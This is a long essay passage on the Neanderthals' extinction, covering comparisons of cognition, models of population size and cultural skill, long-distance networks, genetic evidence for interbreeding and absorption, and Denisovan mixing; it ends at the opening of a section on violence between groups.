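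Villa and Roebroeks compared Neanderthals with modern humans who lived in Africa and south-western Asia between 200,000 and 40,000 years ago, rather than with people who lived much later. They tested eleven proposed explanations for the Neanderthals' disappearance, including differences in language, diet, hunting, weapons and capacity for innovation, and found that none had adequate archaeological support. For example, three late Neanderthal tool traditions lasted about 30,000 years each, and one South African tradition lasted about 20,000 years or more. This is evidence against the view of some archaeologists that African tool traditions changed quickly while European ones did not change.

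Neanderthals and modern humans sometimes had the same skills but used them to different degrees. About 60,000 years ago, Neanderthals at Combe Grenal in France made bladelets, small stone blades once considered a mark of modern humans. Bladelets and the cores they were struck from made up about 5 per cent of the stone tools and debris in two layers at the site. Bladelets are much more common in the Protoaurignacian, a stone tool industry associated with modern humans.

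This comparison is fairer than the older practice of judging Neanderthals against the cave art and carvings of later Europe. It is better evidence against a large gap in everyday skills than against a small gap in mental ability. Populations with equal abilities can leave very different tools, and a modest difference in ability may not show up in tools. Language and memory also leave no direct traces.

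Rare objects can also be missing because there were few people to make them. Suppose archaeologists have found five objects of one kind that modern humans left in a region. If Neanderthals there had the same habits over the same period but lived at one tenth the density, archaeologists would find half an object on average, and none about 61 per cent of the time. Small populations may also lose skills that larger ones keep.

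Neanderthals' low numbers do not explain everything, however. Even at a tenth of the density, Neanderthals could have made as many figurines in their more than 300,000 years in Eurasia as modern humans would in 30,000. Decay has removed some of the older evidence, but the absence of Neanderthal figurines probably reflects a difference in what the two groups made.

That difference need not have been inherited. Modern humans in Africa also left no known figurines for most of their history, and *On the antiquity of language* asks why they took more than 150,000 years to produce what they later made in Europe. If their brains were already capable of it, something else must have changed, such as the number of people or how they shared ideas. Neanderthals could also have had the ability but lacked the right conditions. Alternatively, the modern human brain may have changed late, but then it is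 hard to explain why all living people share its abilities.

Interbreeding makes a very large cognitive gap less likely. According to the study of the raven bone, people from the two populations accepted each other as mates, and their children grew up in a community and had children of their own. This would have been harder if one side had lacked language. Hawks, in *Many people have a little Neandertal in the brain. Does it matter?*, notes that Neanderthal genes also work in the brains of living people, mostly as simple substitutes for the modern versions. But Neanderthal DNA is scarcer in the parts of the genome with the most genes, which suggests that some of it was harmful. Nobody has shown that the harm affected thinking.

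A modest inherited difference therefore remains possible. In *Neanderthals as familiar strangers and the human spark*, Chris Stringer accepts that recent evidence has narrowed the behavioural gap but does not think it has closed.

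## Social networks, long-distance exchange and cumulative culture

Of two populations with equal abilities, the one whose groups have more contact with their neighbours can fare better. Neighbours can take in a band that has run out of food, and can supply it with news and partners. They also give young people more experts to learn from, which helps difficult skills survive for centuries.

### Somewhere to go when food fails

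Suppose hunting fails once every 20 years in each of two valleys, and a band in one has friends in the other. If the failures are unrelated, both valleys fail together about once every 400 years. If the valleys are close enough to share the same weather, the second might also fail in half of the first valley's bad years, leaving the band with nowhere to go once every 40 years. Distant friends are therefore more useful in a crisis than near ones, but people have to walk for days to keep up the friendship.

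The anthropologist Polly Wiessner described such ties among the Ju/'hoansi of the Kalahari, who exchanged gifts such as beadwork with partners up to about 200 kilometres away and could live with them in hard times. Archaeologists look for shells and stone from far away partly because these can be the lasting remains of such friendships. *Inter-band connectivity and climate shaped Neanderthal extinction and Homo sapiens’ dispersal* reports simulations by Vidal-Cordasco's team in which contact between groups was the key influence on the stability of both Neanderthal and *Homo sapiens* populations.

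### How a population keeps a difficult skill

The anthropologist Joseph Henrich (2004), in *Demography and Cultural Evolution*, modelled the second benefit. In his model, each learner tries to copy the most skilled person in a pool of *N* people. Most learners do worse than that person, but a few do better through luck or experiment, and the best of them becomes the example for the next generation. The average change in skill per generation is

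Δz = −α + β(ε + ln N)

Here α is how far a typical learner falls short of the expert, β measures the spread of learners' results, and ε is Euler's constant, about 0.577. Copying losses push skill down. A larger pool pushes it up, because the best of many attempts is usually better than the best of a few. The logarithm means that each doubling of the pool adds the same amount, about 0.69β. Skill holds steady when

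N = e^(α/β − ε)

and declines when the pool is smaller.

For example, suppose bow-making skill is scored in points, and learners typically end up 7 points below the best maker, with a spread β of 1 point. The threshold is then e^(7 − 0.577), or about 616 learners. Average skill falls by about 1.1 points per generation with 200 learners and rises by about 0.5 with 1,000. The table adds an easier skill and a harder one, again with β = 1.

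| Typical copying loss (α) | Learners needed to keep the skill | Change per generation with 200 learners | Change per generation with 1,000 learners |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 83 | +0.9 | +2.5 |
| 7 | 616 | −1.1 | +0.5 |
| 9 | 4,550 | −3.1 | −1.5 |

A fall in population can therefore erode the hardest skills while easier ones keep improving. Henrich expected people to end up with simpler tools that they could copy reliably.

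*N* counts only people who can learn the skill from one another, including people in other groups if they meet often enough. Henrich estimated *N* at 800 to 1,000 for the 4,000 or so people of Tasmania when Europeans arrived, because he left out children and assumed that men and women had different skills. If a quarter of the population counts, a closed community of 20, the size that best fits the Neanderthals of Chagyrskaya, would have five learners and could keep a skill only if α were less than about 2.2 times β. But women there moved between communities, so they could have drawn on a wider pool of knowledge than men who stayed in one community.

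Neanderthals used prepared stone cores for many thousands of years, and they made birch pitch 200,000 years ago and again 80,000 years ago. Either these skills were easier to copy or rediscover than they look, or their users were in regular contact with other groups.

### The Tasmanian case

Henrich built the model to explain why Tasmanians had so few kinds of tools. Rising seas cut Tasmania off from Australia between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived, Tasmanians had about 24 kinds of tools, while Aboriginal Australians across the strait had almost all of these and hundreds more. Bone tools became rarer in Tasmania from about 8,000 years ago and disappeared about 3,500 years ago.

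A harsh climate does not explain the difference well. The people of Tierra del Fuego, at the southern tip of South America, lived further from the equator and also hunted seals. They had bows, nets, barbed harpoons and sewn clothing. There were at least twice as many of them, and they stayed in contact with larger populations to the north.

*Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity* (Vaesen, Collard and colleagues, 2016) disputes this account, arguing that bone points are the only artefact Tasmanians are known to have given up. Making one took little more than breaking a long bone and rubbing the end on a rough stone. Later Tasmanians still wove baskets, built seaworthy bark canoes and mined ochre, all of which are harder. If the paper is right, they lost an easy skill and kept difficult ones, the opposite of what the model predicts. Henrich thought Tasmanians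 had used the bone tools to make warm clothing, which would have been a more demanding craft, but the loss of that clothing is an inference.

### Many small groups in contact

Neanderthals and early modern humans lived in small, scattered groups, so neither population is well described as a single pool of learners. *Late Pleistocene Demography and the Appearance of Modern Human Behavior* (Powell, Shennan and Thomas, 2009) simulated 100 groups whose members moved between them. Children first learned from a parent and could then copy a more skilled adult. Every group started with the same level of skill, and the simulation ran for 100 generations.

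Adding groups beyond about 50 made little difference. Density and movement between groups mattered much more. The team also divided the simulated land into two neighbouring regions, one ten times as dense as the other. Skill stayed higher in the denser region even though people could cross between them. When the two regions had equal density but people in one travelled ten times further, skill stayed higher in the region with more travel.

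Powell, Shennan and Thomas then tried to explain when art, ornaments and other supposedly modern habits appeared in different regions. Using mitochondrial DNA from living people, they estimated that Europe had an effective population size of about 2,900, or one person per 3,060 square kilometres, when such habits became common there 45,000 years ago. Sub-Saharan Africa reached the same density about 101,000 years ago, roughly 10,000 years before many of these habits appeared there. In southern Asia, however, the predicted date was about 22,000 years too early. The estimates also showed no fall in population that could explain why the habits faded in Africa between about 70,000 and 40,000 years ago. The European figure was very uncertain, ranging from 280 to 15,900, so the African match is weak support for the model.

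### Do larger populations have more complicated tools?

Vaesen and colleagues also challenged the assumptions behind both models. They pointed to simulations in which population size made no difference if children copied only a parent, or if everyone copied the most common behaviour. Studies of small societies suggest that children learn mostly from their parents. Henrich had modelled people who copied their parents some of the time and the best expert the rest, and found that skill changed more slowly but the threshold stayed the same. The dispute is therefore mainly about whether people later improve their skills by watching someone better than their parents. A population that has lost its best craftsmen can also improve its skills by practising more.

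Vaesen and colleagues then reviewed eight studies that had tested population size alongside another possible influence on cultural complexity. Two found an effect of population size, one among 10 fishing and farming societies in Oceania and the other among 45 food-producing societies. The other six did not, and four of those linked complexity only to environmental risk, such as an unreliable food supply. Specialization could also explain the two positive results, because larger societies often have specialists who spend more time on one craft.

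Henrich, Powell and other supporters replied in the same journal later in 2016. They argued that the models concern the number of people who share information, which depends on contact as well as population size. The reply is fair, because Henrich had defined *N* that way in 2004 and the simulations of linked groups had shown that total population could matter very little. But it makes the theory harder to test, since we cannot count the people an ancient toolmaker learned from.

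The supporters also cited laboratory experiments, including one in which Maxime Derex and colleagues (2013) had volunteers design arrowheads and fishing nets in a computer game, in groups of 2, 4, 8 or 16. Larger groups were better at keeping and improving their designs. The experiment shows that the mechanism can work when people can see how well others do and want to copy them, but not how strong the effect was among hunter-gatherers, who learned over many years and had good reasons to keep practising.

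Population size has a poor record of explaining differences in tools between societies. It remains plausible, though, that a very small and isolated community would lose its hardest skills. Richerson, Boyd and Bettinger (2009), in *Cultural Innovations and Demographic Change*, attribute such losses to chance and incomplete teaching, and add that large populations also contain more inventors.

### How far stone and shells travelled

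Archaeologists can often match the stone in a tool to the outcrop it came from. Neanderthals in western Europe made most of their tools from stone found within about 20 kilometres, and a small share from stone up to about 100 kilometres away. In central Europe, a few Neanderthal pieces came from more than 200 kilometres away. Modern humans of the Upper Palaeolithic, the period that began with their spread through Europe, more often used stone from over 100 kilometres away, though few pieces came from more than 300 kilometres away.

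The tool whose stone came from furthest away is a poor basis for comparison, because larger collections are more likely to contain a rare find. If one tool in every thousand came from more than 200 kilometres away, a collection of 500 tools would have a 39 per cent chance of including one, and a collection of 5,000 a 99 per cent chance. The share of distant stone is a better measure, and by it modern humans still seem to have moved stone further, though the difference is one of degree.

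Shells show a similar pattern. At Kostenki in Russia, Anikovich and colleagues (2007) reported pierced shells from the Black Sea coast, more than 500 kilometres away. The shells lay beneath ash from the Campanian Ignimbrite eruption, so they are more than about 39,850 years old. At Fumane Cave in Italy, Marco Peresani and colleagues (2013) found an ochre-coated fossil shell in a Neanderthal layer, more than 100 kilometres from its nearest likely source.

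Neither distance shows that people exchanged anything. A shell could have passed from person to person, or one band could have carried it during its yearly travels. Only exchange implies friends who could offer refuge, although a band that travelled 200 kilometres would probably have met other people on the way.

### The people buried at Sungir

Sikora, Seguin-Orlando and colleagues (2017), in *Ancient genomes show social and reproductive behavior of early Upper Paleolithic foragers*, looked for evidence of social networks in DNA. They sequenced the genomes of four people buried at Sungir in Russia about 34,000 years ago. Two were boys buried head to head in one grave with thousands of ivory beads. The four people, including the boys, were at most second cousins, and their genomes showed no sign of close inbreeding.

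A large population does not explain this, since the effective size was only about 200 to 500, similar to that of the modern humans at Ranis. The researchers concluded that people lived in small bands of mostly unrelated members and found partners across a wider network, as living hunter-gatherers do. At Chagyrskaya, by contrast, long identical stretches of DNA were common.

But Sungir is weak evidence about the replacement itself, because its people lived some 6,000 years after the Neanderthals disappeared. The four people there might also have come from more than one band, or lived at slightly different times. The contrast with Neanderthals also depends on which ones we choose, since the woman from Goyet had no excess of long identical stretches of DNA either.

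### Mapping connected land

Burke and colleagues compared the two populations across Europe. According to SciTechDaily, they treated archaeological sites as evidence of where each population could live, then mapped other suitable land using methods that ecologists apply to animal habitats. For modern humans, they used sites with Aurignacian tools. They mapped each population's suitable land separately for cold and mild phases, then worked out how the best areas connected.

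Both populations had suitable land through every change in climate, but its location shifted. Modern humans had more of it in mild phases than in cold ones. Some core regions could have sustained people through bad periods, especially southwestern Europe and, for Neanderthals, southern Iberia. The areas best suited to modern humans were better connected than those best suited to Neanderthals, and often lay along southern coasts, according to IFLScience's *What killed the Neanderthals 40,000 years ago*. Burke told ScienceAlert that "these networks act as a safety net", through which people could share information, find partners and use one another's territory in a crisis.

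The areas best suited to Neanderthals and to Homo sapiens overlapped by at most 5 per cent at any time. Burke and colleagues therefore doubted that competition was the main cause of the Neanderthals' disappearance. They thought competition could still have mattered in western Europe, where the overlap reached into the Neanderthals' core regions. In southeastern Europe, where links between Neanderthal regions were weak, bad luck, small numbers or absorption into Homo sapiens populations seemed more likely causes.

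The maps show where contact would have been easy, but not whether it happened. The researchers based some settings on recent hunter-gatherers (also reported by IFLScience), and Neanderthals may have travelled more or less than those groups. The low overlap is also open to doubt, because modern humans may already have pushed Neanderthals off the best land.

The connections between modern human areas could also be partly a result of the replacement. People made Aurignacian tools for thousands of years after the Neanderthals had gone, so if the maps include sites from that later period, some of the land that linked modern human regions may have been available only because Neanderthals no longer lived there.

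### Connected Neanderthals in Belgium and France

The late Neanderthals of Belgium and France were more closely connected than researchers had expected, according to Universiteit Leiden's *New Nature study reveals surprising diversity among Europe’s last Neandertals* (2026). Yet they disappeared at about the same time as other Neanderthals in western Europe, or earlier. If isolation had caused the Neanderthals' extinction, well-connected groups like these should have lasted longest.

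Genetic connection requires little contact, though. One newcomer per generation can be enough, but that person is no help in a famine and can teach only a few people. The Meuse caves are also close together, so a cold phase that emptied one valley would probably have affected the next. These Neanderthals may have had enough contact to avoid inbreeding but nowhere to go when food failed across the region.

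The modern humans of Zlatý kůň and Ranis had family ties across about 230 kilometres, but they left no detectable descendants among later hunter-gatherers. Such ties may have improved a group's chances of survival, but they did not guarantee it.

### Networks and numbers

It is hard to tell whether networks made modern humans more numerous or greater numbers produced the networks, because density creates contact by itself. If people will walk up to 100 kilometres to see others, they can reach anyone within an area of about 31,400 square kilometres. At one person per 100 square kilometres, that area contains 314 people. At a quarter of that density it contains only 79, even if everyone is just as sociable. The sparser population would have to travel twice as far to have 314 people within reach.

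In Henrich's equation, either change multiplies *N* by four and so adds about 1.4β to the change in skill per generation. Better tools could therefore reflect a denser population or one that travelled further. Powell, Shennan and Thomas also expected better skills to make the population grow in turn, the same feedback as in the model by Gilpin and colleagues.

The people of Ranis had relatives 230 kilometres away when their population was tiny, so long-distance ties did not require large numbers. But their ancestors had recently moved into Europe, and relatives could have lived that far apart because the families were still spreading out. A more useful test would compare the share of stone brought from far away in places where modern humans and Neanderthals were equally sparse. A larger share among modern humans would point to their habits, whereas equal shares would suggest that modern humans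 elsewhere had wider networks mainly because there were more of them.

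## Interbreeding and partial absorption

When a Neanderthal joined a modern human band, the Neanderthal population lost an adult, and any children added Neanderthal DNA to the modern human population. This could have happened often enough to absorb the Neanderthals completely, or too rarely to affect their survival. Geneticists can use DNA from ancient and living people to estimate when it happened and roughly how often.

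### Shared variants

A variant found in both Neanderthals and a living person does not prove interbreeding, because both could have inherited it from a common ancestor. If common ancestry explained all the shared variants, a European should share no more of them with Neanderthals than an African does. Richard Green and colleagues tested this prediction in 2010 with a genome pieced together from three Neanderthals from Vindija in Croatia.

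Their method, the D-statistic, uses places in the genome where the Neanderthal differs from the chimpanzee. The chimpanzee's version, A, is usually the older one, and the Neanderthal's version, B, arose later. At some of these places an African and a European also differ from each other. Written in the order African, European, Neanderthal, chimpanzee, the pattern is ABBA if only the European shares the Neanderthal's version and BABA if only the African does. Then

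D = (ABBA − BABA)/(ABBA + BABA)

*Ancient DNA and the rewriting of human history* explains that the two patterns should be equally common if neither person's ancestors interbred with Neanderthals. With 105,000 ABBA places and 95,000 BABA places, for example, D would be 0.05. Geneticists convert the excess of one pattern over the other into a share of ancestry by comparing it with the excess that a full Neanderthal would show. *Inferring archaic introgression from hominin genetic data* reports that Green and colleagues estimated a share of 1 to 4 per cent for some populations. They also estimated that modern DNA made up less than 1 per cent of their Neanderthal data, which matters because DNA from European laboratory workers would have made the Neanderthals look closer to Europeans.

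People outside Africa could also share more variants with Neanderthals without any interbreeding, if the ancient African population was divided and Neanderthals and the people who later left Africa descended from the same part of it. The D-statistic cannot rule this out, but the length of the shared pieces of DNA can.

### Dating by length

Recombination shortens inherited Neanderthal pieces in every generation, by about one cut per 100 centimorgans, so after *t* generations

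mean length in centimorgans ≈ 100/t

The table applies this formula, with 28 years to a generation. The last column assumes that cuts fall at random.

| Generations since mixing | Years | Mean length (centimorgans) | Pieces longer than 1 centimorgan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 140 | 20 | 95% |
| 10 | 280 | 10 | 90% |
| 80 | 2,240 | 1.25 | 45% |
| 500 | 14,000 | 0.2 | 0.7% |
| 1,700 | 47,600 | 0.06 | almost none |

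Sankararaman, Patterson and colleagues (2012), in *The Date of Interbreeding between Neandertals and Modern Humans*, used this principle to date the last gene flow from Neanderthals into the ancestors of Europeans to between 37,000 and 86,000 years ago, most likely 47,000 to 65,000. Variants shared because of an ancient division in Africa would lie in much shorter pieces of DNA, averaging less than 0.006 centimorgans after 500,000 years, or about 18,000 generations. The result therefore favours interbreeding.

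The DNA of living people is poorly suited to dating the interbreeding precisely. Neanderthal pieces that entered the population 50,500 years ago would now average 0.055 centimorgans, and pieces from 43,500 years ago 0.064. Mixing over thousands of years would leave a blend of lengths that is hard to distinguish from the result of a single short episode. The shortest pieces are also the easiest to miss, which makes the average look longer and the date more recent. *An Extended Admixture Pulse Model Reveals the Limitations to Human–Neandertal Introgression Dating* lists later estimates of 41,000 to 54,000 years from living Europeans and 50,000 to 60,000 from the ancient man from Ust'-Ishim in Siberia. Ancient people lived closer to the interbreeding, so their pieces are longer, and the same difference in date changes the length more.

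### Recent ancestors and the main episode

Neanderthal ancestry is higher when the mixing is recent, as in the man from Peștera cu Oase in Romania. *Midfacial Morphology and Neandertal–Modern Human Interbreeding* gives his Neanderthal share as 6 to 9 per cent. A Neanderthal great-great-grandparent, four generations back, would contribute on average one sixteenth of a person's DNA, or 6.25 per cent. Adding the 2 per cent or so that everyone outside Africa had already inherited gives about 8 per cent. A single Neanderthal ancestor six generations back would bring the total to only about 4 per cent, so he had either a closer Neanderthal ancestor or more than one.

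*Initial Upper Palaeolithic humans in Europe had recent Neanderthal ancestry* reports the genomes of three people from Bacho Kiro in Bulgaria, all of whom also had Neanderthal ancestors a few generations back. *Midfacial Morphology* estimates six or seven generations. Pieces of DNA inherited from that far back average about 14 to 17 centimorgans. The 2024 study of the Ranis and Zlatý kůň genomes estimates 10 to 20 generations for both Oase and Bacho Kiro. By either estimate, Neanderthals had children with modern humans, or with people of partly modern human descent, no more than about 600 years before these people lived.

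The Ranis people had no such recent ancestors, so their DNA is better for dating the older mixing. *Earliest modern human genomes constrain timing of Neanderthal admixture* estimates that it happened 56 to 98 generations before they lived, or about 1,600 to 2,800 years at 29 years per generation. Adding this to the radiocarbon age of the best-preserved man, 43,400 to 46,580 years, gives 45,000 to 49,000 years ago. The paper links this mixing to the episode that everyone outside Africa shares because Neanderthal pieces in the Ranis and Zlatý kůň genomes lie in the same places as those in later people and often have the same edges, which separate episodes would rarely produce.

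Iasi, Chintalapati and colleagues (2024), in *Neanderthal ancestry through time*, reached a similar date from the genomes of 59 ancient and 275 living people. They attribute the vast majority of Neanderthal DNA to one long period of mixing between 50,500 and 43,500 years ago, and found no sign of a second episode in the ancestors of East Asians. The two results largely agree, but the end of that period is doubtful because Ranis people who lived about 45,000 years ago cannot have inherited DNA from later mixing. Any such mixing must have added little DNA, or the later dates must reflect uncertainty in the estimate.

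### Why about two per cent remains

The two per cent is the Neanderthal DNA that remained after natural selection. Selection removed weakly harmful variants more effectively in the larger modern human population than it had among Neanderthals, where those variants were common, and it removed the Neanderthal DNA around them too.

Selection against Neanderthal DNA was strongest in the first generations after interbreeding, because early descendants inherited the harmful DNA in large blocks. If Neanderthals were 40 per cent less fit than modern humans, the minimum that Harris and Nielsen estimated, and the harm was spread evenly over their genome, a child with one Neanderthal parent would be about 20 per cent less fit than a child of two modern humans. A descendant four generations later, whose genome was one thirty-second Neanderthal, would be only about 1 per cent less fit, so selection would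 barely affect them.

In *Limits of long-term selection against Neandertal introgression* (2019), Petr, Pääbo and colleagues simulated selection against Neanderthal DNA in modern humans. They used effective population sizes of 1,000 for Neanderthals and 10,000 for modern humans, and started the modern humans with 10 per cent Neanderthal ancestry. That share fell abruptly for about 10 generations, then settled close to the level in real people. Harris and Nielsen's earlier simulations had shown the same pattern.

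An earlier study had instead reported a steady decline in Europeans' Neanderthal ancestry over 45,000 years. According to The Scientist's *Neanderthal Ancestry in Europeans Unchanged for Last 45,000 Years*, Benjamin Vernot and colleagues on the Petr team repeatedly tried to reproduce that decline in a model before suspecting a problem with the statistic behind it. That statistic measured how much of a person's ancestry resembled that of East Africans and counted the rest as archaic. When people from western Eurasia moved into Africa in later millennia, Africans became more similar to recent Europeans, and those Europeans' Neanderthal share appeared to shrink.

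Petr and colleagues instead measured similarity to the Vindija Neanderthal directly, using the Altai Neanderthal as a reference. They found no significant decline in Neanderthal ancestry. Their method lowered the estimate for the 40,000-year-old man from Tianyuan in China from 5 per cent to 2.1 per cent. A loss of about half a percentage point over the whole period remains possible because there are few old genomes.

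Harmful variants were unevenly spread across the genome. Geneticists have identified five large regions, called deserts, where living people have no Neanderthal DNA. The Ranis people already had none there, though one piece in the woman from Zlatý kůň falls in a desert. Most deserts therefore formed within about 80 generations of the mixing. Petr and colleagues found that selection against Neanderthal DNA was strongest in stretches that control when genes are active, rather than in those that code for proteins. Other Neanderthal variants survived because they were useful, and *Unraveling Human History* (Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Anthropology, 2024) lists ones affecting immunity, skin colour and metabolism.

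The starting share of Neanderthal ancestry was therefore several times higher than today's 2 per cent. *Tracing Neanderthal ancestry patterns through successive population expansions in Europe* (Tsoupas, Quilodrán and colleagues, 2026) estimates that it was up to 6 to 10 per cent in the first few generations. This estimate depends on how harmful the Neanderthal variants were, since a lower starting share and weaker selection against them could also have left 2 per cent.

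### DNA that moved one way

Bossoms Mesa and colleagues note that all 13 sequenced modern humans from Eurasia who lived more than 40,000 years ago carry Neanderthal DNA, but none of the 16 Neanderthals from the past 50,000 years of the record with comparable data shows recent modern human ancestry.

The count of 13 against none overstates the asymmetry. Everyone descended from the main episode carries its DNA, so the 13 are mostly evidence of one event. The fair comparison is between people with recent ancestors from the other population. Bossoms Mesa and colleagues count four such modern humans, with Neanderthal ancestors 4 to 10 generations back. If such ancestry had been equally common in both populations, all four cases would fall among the modern humans only about 3 per cent of the time. But three of the four lived at Bacho Kiro and may have inherited their Neanderthal DNA from the same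 ancestors. The sample of Neanderthals is also small. If one Neanderthal in six had had a recent modern human ancestor, a sample of 16 would still include none about 5 per cent of the time.

The test can also miss small contributions. Suppose a Neanderthal had inherited 2 per cent of its DNA from modern humans who interbred with its ancestors 500 generations earlier, the longest interval Bossoms Mesa and colleagues consider. The two copies of its genome together measure roughly 7,000 centimorgans, so 140 of them would be modern human, in about 700 pieces. Only about five of those pieces would be longer than 1 centimorgan. If the interbreeding had happened only 100 generations earlier, about 50 pieces would be that long, so more recent mixing would be hard to miss.

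Bossoms Mesa and colleagues offer several explanations for the imbalance. Modern humans may have mixed with Neanderthals early, when few had left Africa, so that all later groups inherited Neanderthal DNA. Neanderthals were already spread over a continent, so mixing would have affected only a few local groups. Unequal numbers, mate preferences or differences in the children's survival could also explain the imbalance. Mixed children may also have grown up mostly in modern human groups.

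Location alone might explain much of the Belgian result. Neanderthal DNA in living people resembles the Vindija genome slightly more than the Goyet one, so most of the mixing probably took place outside northwestern Europe. Harmful variants in Neanderthal DNA are a poor explanation, because modern human DNA should have carried fewer of them. Selection would therefore have tended to spread modern human DNA among Neanderthals, unless particular combinations of genes from the two populations were harmful.

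Chris Stringer prefers the explanation that mixed families lived with modern humans. In BBC Science Focus' *The Neanderthal extinction mystery just got even stranger*, he suggests that late Neanderthals lost fertile members to *Homo sapiens* groups, and that this one-way loss may have contributed to their disappearance. If Neanderthal communities lost one member in 20 this way each generation, and births otherwise just balanced deaths, less than 1 per cent of the population would remain after 100 generations.

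We cannot tell from DNA whether the Neanderthals who interbred with Homo sapiens were mostly men or mostly women. Nobody living is known to carry Neanderthal mitochondrial DNA, which might suggest that they were mostly men. But chance would probably have eliminated it even if 5 per cent of women in a small population had carried it. The X chromosome does not settle the question either. Women have two copies and men one, so the Neanderthal share on the X would be two thirds of the share on the other chromosomes if every Neanderthal parent had been a man, and four thirds if every one had been a woman. Living people have much less Neanderthal DNA on the X than even two thirds would give, so selection must have removed some of it, and that selection hides any imbalance between the sexes.

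### Could Neanderthals have been absorbed?

Amadei, Lin and Fattorini modelled absorption in the opposite direction, with modern humans joining Neanderthal groups. Edwards, in *A Math Equation May Help Solve the Neanderthal Extinction Mystery*, describes the Neanderthals as small "islands" that receive repeated immigrants from a large modern human "mainland". In the standard mathematics for such a case, if newcomers provide a fraction *m* of a group's parents in each generation, the original population's share after *t* generations is

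(1 − m)ᵗ

For the Neanderthal share to fall to 1 per cent in 10,000 years, *m* must be about 1.3 per cent. In a community of 20, that is one newcomer about every four generations. Over 30,000 years, one every 12 generations would be enough. Absorption can therefore be too slow for anyone living through it to notice.

The result holds only if the newcomers' home population is effectively unlimited and takes in no Neanderthal DNA itself, because otherwise immigrants would bring some of it back. Neanderthal groups also have to survive as communities for the whole period, and mixed children have to stay in them and survive and reproduce as well as anyone else.

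The model also needs a longer overlap than seems to have occurred in Europe. At the rates above, after 5,000 years the last Neanderthals would still have had 10 to 46 per cent Neanderthal ancestry, with the rest from modern humans. Complete absorption within 5,000 years would take about one newcomer every two generations in each community of 20. The DNA of so many recent immigrants would be easy to detect in late Neanderthals, but they show none.

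The other possibility is that modern human groups absorbed the Neanderthals. If every Neanderthal had joined them, and all had been equally likely to leave descendants, the starting share of Neanderthal DNA would have been

1/(1 + R)

where *R* is the number of modern humans per Neanderthal. Tsoupas and colleagues estimate that *R* was between 2.3 and 9.7, though their data constrain it poorly. The table gives the share that complete absorption predicts, and the proportion of Neanderthals who would have had to join to produce a starting share of 6 or 10 per cent.

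| Modern humans per Neanderthal | Starting share if all Neanderthals joined | Proportion joining for a 6% start | Proportion joining for a 10% start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.3 | 30% | 15% | 26% |
| 5 | 17% | 32% | 56% |
| 9.7 | 9% | 62% | more than all |

If modern humans were almost ten times as numerous as Neanderthals, complete absorption would produce a Neanderthal share of ancestry of about 9 per cent. This is within the estimated range, so the small amount of Neanderthal DNA in living people does not by itself rule out absorption.

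Geography and timing are harder to reconcile with absorption. The table treats all Neanderthals and all modern humans as one mixed population, but the DNA came mostly from one part of the Neanderthal range. *A high-coverage Neandertal genome from the Altai Mountains reveals population structure* compared pieces of Neanderthal DNA in 4,091 living people outside Africa with the known Neanderthal genomes, and about four times as many matched western Neanderthals as eastern ones. If modern humans had absorbed Neanderthals everywhere, people in each region should carry DNA from the Neanderthals who lived there. Mixing should also have continued in Europe until the last Neanderthals disappeared, leaving later Europeans with clearly more Neanderthal DNA than people elsewhere, but living Europeans carry slightly less than East Asians.

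There is a faint sign that mixing continued in Europe. Among 102 hunter-gatherers who lived before farming, Tsoupas and colleagues found that Neanderthal ancestry increased from southeast to northwest. Their spatial simulations reproduced this pattern when modern humans entered from the southeast and mixed with Neanderthals as they advanced. But distance and sample age together accounted for only about a fifth of the variation in Neanderthal ancestry between people.

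The simulations match that pattern only if fewer than 0.8 per cent of contacts between the two populations produced fertile children. The real rate was probably higher, because the simulations begin after selection had removed most of the Neanderthal DNA. A low rate does not show that the two populations were biologically incompatible. The team also estimated, with much less confidence, that only about 5 per cent of contacts between later hunter-gatherers and farmers led to mixing, though both were modern humans.

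The number of Neanderthals who joined may also have been tiny. If the ancestors of everyone outside Africa numbered 5,000 breeding adults, and their Neanderthal share took 250 generations, or 7,000 years, to reach 10 per cent, then about two Neanderthals would have had to join each generation. The Neanderthals had an effective population size of about 2,400, so they would have lost less than 0.1 per cent of their breeding adults per generation, and a slight increase in births could have made up the loss.

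Stringer's suggestion therefore works only if many more Neanderthals joined bands that left no descendants. This is possible, since the Oase man's people had recently taken in a Neanderthal and then disappeared. If the total had been ten times higher, an otherwise stable Neanderthal population would have shrunk to about a tenth of its size over 250 generations. I think absorption probably sped up the decline in some places, but the evidence does not support it as the main cause.

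### Mixing with Denisovans

Svante Pääbo of the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Anthropology, who led the Neanderthal genome work, called this outcome "leaky replacement", meaning that modern humans replaced archaic populations after a modest amount of interbreeding. He applied the idea to the Denisovans as well. *Understanding human evolutionary history*, a report of a 2012 meeting, gives his estimate that people in Papua New Guinea and other parts of Melanesia had 5.8 per cent Denisovan ancestry, more than twice his figure for Neanderthal ancestry outside Africa.

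Modern humans interbred with Denisovans after their main mixing with Neanderthals. Every population with Denisovan DNA also has Neanderthal DNA from that shared episode, so their ancestors must have mixed with Neanderthals first. The Denisovan mixing therefore happened after about 49,000 to 45,000 years ago.

Modern humans interbred with Denisovans more than once. In *Multiple Deeply Divergent Denisovan Ancestries in Papuans* (2019), Guy Jacobs and colleagues studied 161 genomes from Island Southeast Asia and New Guinea. The Denisovan DNA in Papuans came from two populations that had separated more than 350,000 years ago, and people in East Asia had DNA from a third Denisovan population. Differences that old are unlikely to have survived within one well-mixed population, so modern humans probably met Denisovans in several places.

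Jacobs and colleagues argued that one of these populations lived near New Guinea and was still interbreeding with modern humans close to the end of the Pleistocene, which was about 12,000 years ago. If they are right, some Denisovans outlived the Neanderthals by more than 20,000 years. Their evidence is the DNA of living people, from which such dates are hard to estimate precisely. Denisovan DNA segments from mixing 30,000 years ago would now average about 0.09 centimorgans long, compared with 0.06 for mixing 45,000 years ago. Excavators have found no confirmed Denisovan bones in New Guinea to support the later date.

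## Violence and disease

Neanderthals and modern humans who met sometimes had children together, but they could also have killed or infected one another. Killing and infection are harder to trace than interbreeding because few fatal wounds mark the skeleton, few skeletons survive, and most infections leave no mark on bone.

### Killing between groups

Chimpanzees regularly kill their neighbours without weapons. Michael Wilson and colleagues (2014) compiled records of 152 killings by chimpanzees from long-term studies across Africa. About two thirds were attacks on members of another community, and the attackers typically outnumbered the victim eight to one. John Mitani and colleagues (2010) described a community at Ngogo in Uganda that killed members of neighbouring groups over ten years and then enlarged its territory by 22 per cent.

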